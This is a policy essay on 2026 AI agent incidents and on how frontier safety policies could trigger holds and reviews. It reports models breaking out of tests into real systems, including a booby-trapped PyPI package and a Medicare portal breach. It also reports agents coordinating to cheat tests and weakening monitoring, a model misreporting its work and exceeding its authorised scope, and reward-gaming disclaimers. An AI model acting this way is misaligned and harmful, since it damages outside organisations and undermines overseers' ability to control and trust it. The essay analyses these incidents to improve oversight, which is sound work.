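On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. In response, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that staff began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By Friday they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. They notified the affected organisations on Monday, though they couldn't immediately reach one, and published their findings on 30 July.

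In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs of the exercise, it got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
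- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

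In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they found was simulated. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, reversed this judgement after further experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

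The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the run, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the original model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic called biased reasoning. The research model's decision to stop looked less reassuring after researchers reran parts of its attack, because it usually kept going.

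Anthropic explained that in July it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Its hasty conclusion also made its products look better than the corrected one did, as the theory of self-interested discretion would predict. But the company publicly corrected the conclusion within weeks and released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

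Discovery took far longer than the response. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. None of its own triggers had started the original search, and it might not have looked when it did if OpenAI hadn't disclosed an incident of its own. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

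Anthropic hadn't anticipated the behaviour in its pre-release tests either. None of them combined a task that had no legitimate solution with mixed signals about whether the targets were real. The company has since added one that does. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Anthropic also replaced some discretion with automatic triggers. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access or tries to break out of a test, software now blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has asked outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" in their prompts, instead of "You do not have internet access". A model can follow the new wording even if someone has misconfigured the machine. But one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning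 after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

### The alert that didn't stop a test

OpenAI had more warning of its own incident. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Many of the key events leading to the attack on Hugging Face happened between 7 and 13 July, so staff had at least ten days after the alert to stop the test, which might have prevented the attack.

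The software had worked, but apparently no rule required anyone to stop the test. Such a rule would also have interrupted harmless tests. When Anthropic searched its own recent tests, it found several misconfigurations that models had used without breaking into any outside system.

Those interruptions would be worthwhile if they wasted less work than the break-ins they prevented. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. Suppose that stopping a test wastes one day of work and missing a break-in wastes 14. Stopping is then worthwhile if more than one in 14 alerts would otherwise be followed by a break-in. This simplified calculation includes only the company's losses. Including the victims' losses would justify stopping for even less reliable alerts.

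OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research, another independent research firm, to analyse the incident, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period excludes the 27 June decision, which matters most for judging whether discretion failed. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* quotes people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed the break-in only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. This is compatible with the June alert, because staff could have known about the message board without realising that an attack had followed.

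In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in their tests. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of this, and it argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. That was partly true. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a hijacked wiki doesn't clearly fit either category. But OpenAI could still have disclosed the incident without a standard, and The Next Web also cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks.

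OpenAI published six more incidents in September under a new disclosure process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October its list had grown to 19. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The grading software marked some of the resulting answers correct despite the break-in. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all such activity.

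ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had also described agents weakening the company's monitoring of them.

### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

The slowest documented notification concerned a breach of an Australian government website. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

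| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which helps to explain the first 54 days of the delay. The next 29 days are harder to justify, because OpenAI had already documented the break-in. It may have known for even longer than 29 days, since 12 August is only the latest date by which its security team had recorded the incident.

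OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered to brief the agency. It disclosed that its model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server, and it reported no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. But the agency first had to confirm that the flaw existed, as it would with any tip from a stranger. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

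No rule seems to have clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia within a fixed time. Australia had no mandatory reporting of AI incidents. California and the EU set deadlines for reporting incidents to their own authorities, and it is doubtful that this incident was serious enough to trigger them. OpenAI's policy on disclosing flaws it finds in other people's software doesn't set a strict timetable for publication. That flexibility gives owners time to fix a flaw that a researcher has found but not exploited, but it makes less sense when the finder's own agent has already broken in. OpenAI's email resembled an ordinary report of a flaw, though the documents don't show whether staff were following the policy.

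A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have made OpenAI write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, or the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. That would have required better monitoring at OpenAI and an address in Canberra that somebody checked more than once a day.

Australia now plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That word would leave room for argument, because a company searching billions of records might consider a month rapid. A government review recommended considering "mandatory, time-bound" reporting, including for misaligned behaviour, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reported.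 The trigger for reporting also matters. Albanese called the break-in's direct effects "minor", so a duty to report only serious harm might not have covered it, but a duty to report any unauthorised access would have.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was also more deceptive, because it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes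 used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

These faults aren't among the dangerous capabilities for which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds. But OpenAI's safety overview of the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that applied before employees could use such models. The company also raised its alignment thresholds for training after the Hugging Face incident. So staff had some written basis for stopping a model, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the scores it needed.

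It is unclear how much of OpenAI's decision to shelve the model was judgement. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fixed pass mark. Jain's comparison with the previous model suggests a rule that a new model must not be worse than the last. The two rules could give different results. If the pass mark allowed false reports in 5% of tasks, and the rate rose from 1% in the old model to 3% in the new one, the new model would meet the pass mark but break the other rule. OpenAI may also have had neither rule and weighed the model's faults against its improvements.

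In any of these cases, OpenAI had changed since April 2025, when it used its deception tests mostly to track progress and released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. This time, deception was one reason it stopped a finished and more capable model. Its promise after withdrawing GPT-4o may have contributed, as may a summer of embarrassing incidents. Albanese had publicly criticised the company four days before the announcement, and another model that exceeded its instructions could have done it a lot of damage. OpenAI also lost less by stopping the model because it expected its next ones to be more capable.

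### Where judgement helped and where it caused delay

| Case | When staff first saw a sign | What they did | What they had in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Before the release on 24 April 2025 | Released it, then began withdrawing it on 28 April | A norm against flattery, with no test to enforce it |
| Claude's test incidents | 23 July 2026, months after the earliest ones | Stopped the tests the same day | No known trigger for a search |
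| Hugging Face break-in | About a month before 27 June 2026 | Let the test continue | No known rule on when to stop |
| Medicare break-in | By 12 August 2026 | Emailed the agency on 10 September | No clear deadline |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | During tests before its planned release | Cancelled the release | A standard whose details are private |

People were most useful when they noticed something that nobody had thought to measure. The GPT-4o testers did this, as did Anthropic's staff in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. The staff saw the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The reward score alone would not have shown a problem. Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the tasks so that the model wouldn't learn the habit again.

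Judgement worked less well when staff had to decide whether a warning justified interrupting work. OpenAI's on-call team let its test continue, and Anthropic had a similar problem with training tasks that models could cheat on. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. Software flagged suspicious tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use too long. This fits the prediction that discretion breaks down when cases arrive faster than people can think about them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks, and it returned those to use only after fixing them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

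A written trigger would probably have helped most with the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, because staff already had the evidence and mainly needed a reason to act on it. It would have helped less with GPT-4o. OpenAI could have written a rule about sycophancy only if it had expected the problem, and its testers were mostly worried about changes in tone and style.

These comparisons depend mostly on what the companies chose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the transcripts, decide which incidents to report and write the explanations. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases outside tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more detail gives the catalogue more to include, so these counts don't show whose agents misbehave more often. The catalogue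 also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. The Medicare documents are valuable because a government released them, and they revealed a month's delay that OpenAI had little reason to publicise.

Anthropic admits, though, that its checks before release gave no warning of such severe misalignment, and that the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find at that stage. In August, Anthropic also reported that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of frontier AI development.

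Shelving a model protects customers, but a model can do harm before release. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, and Claude's attacks all happened in Anthropic's pre-release tests. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain said the company wanted its development to be safe internally as well as for users, according to Ray.

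## How could a frontier safety policy prepare for behaviour it cannot name?

When OpenAI's on-call staff found agents using an improvised message board in June 2026, they had to decide what the behaviour meant and whether to stop the test. No policy could have explained behaviour that nobody had anticipated, but one could have required staff to stop the test while someone investigated. Proposals for better frontier safety policies differ mainly in how much they would settle in advance and who would decide the rest.

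### Rules now or rules later?

Some people want more specific triggers that companies can't rewrite. The EU Code's measurable thresholds go in this direction. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants incident reporting to be mandatory. Arnold also wants governments to have response powers in place before the next major incident.

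Precise triggers might also help competitors cooperate. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments on climate change in which players who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing when they didn't know the threshold for catastrophe. Each AI company might similarly assume that a vague threshold is still some way off.

But someone has to foresee a danger before writing a specific trigger for it. The same paper lists several dangers that existing policies miss, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but then can't improve itself, and psychological harm that builds up over long use. Companies could write triggers for both, but neither trigger would have covered OpenAI's agents taking over the German wiki.

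*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as that frontier AI should be safe and secure, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. In the meantime, regulators and independent testers would have to supervise developers closely, perhaps with some regulators working permanently in developers' offices. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. A few requirements could be rules from the start, such as which kinds of information developers must report about their models.

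This advice depends on seven assumptions, including that people understand the risks poorly, that developers are best placed to invent safety measures, and that regulators can judge such measures more easily than they can design them. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if any of these is wrong. American nuclear regulators did roughly the opposite, starting with concrete rules and adding principles later.

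A company may interpret a principle to suit itself, but it may also obey the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose, so companies' self-interest doesn't settle whether principles or rules are better.

*The coordination gap* proposes planning for failure instead of trying to predict it. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they would set aside. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Such plans can be useful even if the scenario never happens. A company that has rehearsed warning a power station about a break-in knows who makes the call, and might have told Australia about the Medicare breach sooner.

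Anthropic's current policy relies more on the company's own judgement, explained in published reports. The people who know the model best make the decision, and they can respond to dangers nobody has listed. But outsiders can't stop a release. The remaining option is to give an outside body the power to stop it, as the US government did in June 2026.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

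The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order contained no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

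The government's discretion let it act only three days after the release on a problem that no published rule described. It also led Anthropic to train new software that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and to promise the government earlier access to powerful models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

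The withdrawal probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models in one test could produce the same exploit. It adds that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic benefits from this account, but the government hasn't published any evidence against it. The new software also blocks more harmless requests than the old one.

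The lack of published criteria made the action more harmful. Anthropic didn't know what it had to fix, and its competitors didn't know whether their models would be next. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. Anthropic has since proposed scoring techniques that exploit such weaknesses by how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would have scored low on ability gained if weaker models really could do the same things.

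Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out a political motive. The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, during a dispute over military use of its models. Adam Conner concedes in his Center for American Progress article that the June action may have been legitimate. But under unpublished rules, an administration could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's without anyone learning why.

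The US government finished a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models in August but has kept it secret. In October it withheld all 30 records that a nonprofit had requested, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July (*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). Large companies have seen the rules, but open-source developers were mostly left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, Conner, 2026). Schuett and colleagues assumed that frontier developers could cope with regulatory uncertainty because they are rich. That seems right for Anthropic, but smaller developers don't have its lawyers or its contacts in Washington.

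### Fix the procedure, leave the verdict open

A policy can combine the speed of the June order with more of the predictability of a rule. It would set in advance who stops the work and for how long, who then decides, and what they must publish, but leave the decision to them. A company would accept this procedure before knowing which of its models would be stopped, much as ICML's reviewers accepted a ban before they began reviewing.

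The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, comes close to this design. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company covered, which earns $500 million a year from AI, that is nearly 15 times its daily AI revenue.

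The bill's trigger covers any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, so nobody has to predict the goal. But it excludes incidents during structured testing, and many of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. The bill defines such testing as taking place in a "controlled environment", and lawyers could dispute whether a test with an accidental internet connection qualifies. A better trigger would apply wherever the model was running.

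A trigger can also depend on people's doubts instead of the model's actions. Before GPT-4o's release, its testers felt something was off but couldn't point to a forbidden act. A policy could require a delay whenever two testers independently report such a concern in writing.

The hold that follows should be short and automatic, and it should mean only that someone else will look at the logs. The engineer on duty can then stop a test on a suspicion. If stopping it implied that the model was dangerous, the engineer would want to be sure first.

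The person who then decides should have no commercial stake in the model and should be able to see any records they want. A company that chooses what its reviewers see can steer them, as OpenAI could by limiting the outside review of the Hugging Face incident to one week. Independence from the company doesn't guarantee fairness, as the suspicions about the June order show. A reviewer who loses nothing from a delay may be too cautious, since people will blame them for a disaster but seldom for an unnecessary delay.

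A deadline limits that caution, provided the policy says what happens if the reviewer misses it. Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the order stands, so a missed deadline can keep a model offline.

The reviewer should also have to explain in writing why the hold was imposed and what would end it. In June, Anthropic could have learned what to fix from one page of this kind. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order, but it doesn't clearly require the secretary to give the company reasons.

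Outsiders whose systems a model may have entered need to hear about it before the company has finished investigating. They can change their passwords, and they may have records that the company lacks. When the government restricts a model, the bill makes the company notify the model's users, but that wouldn't help a hospital that the model had broken into if the hospital had never been a customer.

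An appeal lets someone correct a reviewer's mistake. The bill lets companies appeal to a federal appeals court, which is useful against a long shutdown but too slow for a hold of a few days. It doesn't let an employee appeal if they think the government has let a model resume too soon.

Finally, every exception should expire. The theory of escape clauses suggests that using one should carry some burden, and having to justify an exception again every two weeks is a modest one. Long holds should expire too. The bill sets no expiry date for the government's orders, so a shutdown could outlast the problem that caused it.

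### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any company's policy.

> 1. If a model appears to have done something nobody authorised that could affect anyone outside its task, whoever notices must stop the activity. A release must also stop if two testers independently say in writing that the model's behaviour worries them, even if they can't explain why.
> 2. The hold lasts up to 72 hours and also covers other copies of the model with the same access.
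> 3. A duty reviewer, whom the regulator appoints and the company can't dismiss, may see any record and must lift, narrow or extend the hold within the 72 hours. If the reviewer doesn't decide, a deputy has another 24 hours to do so. If the deputy doesn't decide either, the hold ends. No extension may exceed 14 days without a new decision.
> 4. The reviewer must give a written reason and say what would end an extended hold. The company must publish this within 30 days, with only the redactions the reviewer accepts.
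> 5. Within 24 hours of the hold starting, the company must phone any outsider whose systems or data the model may have touched.
> 6. The company, or the person who raised the alarm, may appeal to a panel of three, which must answer within 48 hours. The hold continues during the appeal.
> 7. The panel may grant an exception for one model and one activity. It must name the person responsible, and the exception expires after 14 days.

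Ending the hold when nobody decides is debatable. It stops reviewers from blocking work through neglect, but a company could exploit it by sending them more cases than they can handle. Under the bill, the hold continues until someone decides, which is safer in an emergency but easier to abuse.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Imagine that a company has 12 copies of an agent collecting information on harbour fees.

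| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, software reports that one agent has logged in to a harbour authority's database with a password it found online. The engineer on duty can't tell whether the authority meant the password to be public. She stops all 12 agents. |
| 1 | Her manager objects that the agents have nearly finished and that restarting them will waste a day's computing. He can't lift the hold, but he sends his objection to the reviewer. |
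| 5 | The company phones the harbour authority and gives it the time of the login, the account and a list of the files the agent opened. |
| 9 | The authority changes the password. It also finds a similar login from the previous week, which the company had missed. |
| 14 | The reviewer lets eight agents resume without internet access, because they already have the data they need. |
| 56 | After reading the previous week's logs, the reviewer extends the hold on the other four until the company blocks them from using passwords that nobody gave them. |
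| 60 | The company appeals, because it needs one of the four for a customer demonstration on Friday afternoon. |
| 80 | On Friday morning, the panel lets that agent run for up to 14 days while a named employee watches it. The other three remain stopped until the company has made the change. |

The engineer only had to notice that the agent might have done something unauthorised, and nobody had to decide at 2 a.m. whether it was misaligned, reckless or just following careless instructions. The early phone call also helped the company, because the harbour authority found a login that the company's monitoring had missed.

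The procedure still needed judgement throughout. The reviewer had to work out which agents could safely resume, and the panel had to weigh a customer demonstration against the chance of another break-in. A different panel might have refused the exception. The clause wouldn't prevent such inconsistency between panels, but the written reasons would let people notice it.

### What false alarms cost

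The harbour authority might have answered at hour 9 that it had published the password on purpose, which would have made the hold a false alarm. Most holds would probably be false alarms. Suppose a company has 40 holds a year, each lasting 3 days, and only 2 are justified. The other 38 cause 114 days of delay, or 57 days for each justified hold.

| Arrangement | Holds | Justified | Days lost to false alarms | Days lost per justified hold |
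|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 40 | 2 | 114 | 57 |
| Half as many holds, equally accurate | 20 | 1 | 57 | 57 |
| A quick check ends 30 false alarms after a day | 40 | 2 | 54 | 27 |
| A broader trigger | 100 | 3 | 291 | 97 |

Halving the number of holds saves time but doesn't reduce the delay per intervention if the company also misses one of the two real incidents. A quick check helps more, provided that it doesn't dismiss a real incident. With a broader trigger, the delay averages 97 days per intervention, but this average understates the effect of broadening, because the third intervention alone adds 177 days.

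Whether 57 days is too much depends on what the holds delay and what they prevent. They would usually delay one experiment at a time, while the rest of the company carried on. If a day's delay to an experiment costs $100,000, another invented figure, each useful intervention costs $5.7 million. That would be well worth it if one of the two justified holds prevented a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, but not if both only kept an agent from reading some unimportant files.

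Withdrawing a public model is far more disruptive per day. Anthropic said the models in the June order served hundreds of millions of people, most of whom were presumably not looking for software flaws. A narrower hold might have been enough. Since Fable 5's return, Anthropic has sent the requests it blocks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to that model for three days while officials studied Amazon's report, leaving other requests unaffected. The *AI Kill Switch Act* lists similar partial measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities and moving users to an earlier version.

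Frequent false alarms can also make people stop taking alarms seriously. *The coordination gap* warns that they damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Anthropic had a version of this problem when its reviewers dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks. If 38 of 40 holds turn out to be false alarms, an engineer may reasonably expect the next one to be false too. That is a reason to make stopping compulsory and to keep the first check short enough that people don't resent it.

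### Would companies get around it?

Good evidence supports the objection that companies can argue their way out of vague triggers. OpenAI's staff and managers disagreed about what counted as a credible and imminent risk, and xAI exempted its coding model even from a numerical limit. A manager could also argue around the sample clause by claiming that an instruction to "find the data" authorised the agent to use any password it found. But the clause reduces the reward for arguing. Winning the argument at hour 1 would save at most a few days, and the person who started the hold doesn't have to win the argument. The clause would work less well if managers punished engineers for stopping too often.

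Competition might lead companies to waive their holds. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause and OpenAI's escape clause show that companies weaken long-term promises under competition, but it is conjecture that they would also waive a three-day hold. They should be less tempted to do so, because three days seldom decide a race, though they might if a rival were launching the same week. A law that applied to every large developer would reduce the temptation further. Some supporters of the *AI Kill Switch Act* argue that good controls actually make companies faster. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, predicted in a statement from Rep. Lieu's office that developers who can shut down their agents will release them sooner and win more customers. There isn't much evidence for that yet.

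Companies may also treat procedures as paperwork. Schuett and colleagues worry that detailed rules encourage box-ticking, and *The coordination gap* concedes that companies might file impressive plans they have no intention or ability to carry out. Both predictions are plausible, but no frontier company is known to have run a procedure like the sample clause long enough to test them. OpenAI emailed a general address for security reports. A company could meet a duty to notify in the same way without reaching anyone who understood the message, so the sample clause requires a phone call. A regulator could also stage a fake incident without warning and time the response. If a reviewer lifted 30 holds in a row within minutes and gave the same reason each time, that would suggest nobody was reading the logs.

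The objection that published triggers invite gaming is well supported for people, since ICML's hidden phrases and Wikipedia's list of signs both had this weakness. It is much less certain that a model would learn to avoid a trigger because its developer had published it. Claude Mythos Preview learned to add disclaimers that earned it a reward, so a model might learn to hide unauthorised actions if training rewarded it for avoiding holds. Developers could reduce that risk by keeping the number of holds out of the training rewards. Describing triggers in general terms also reveals less than listing forbidden acts.

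A company could most easily game the sample clause by monitoring its models less, because a hold begins only when somebody notices something. Even Anthropic overlooked its own test incidents for months. A company could leave its logs unread and truthfully report no holds all year. The clause therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring, and the duty reviewer should be free to search old logs without waiting for an alarm.
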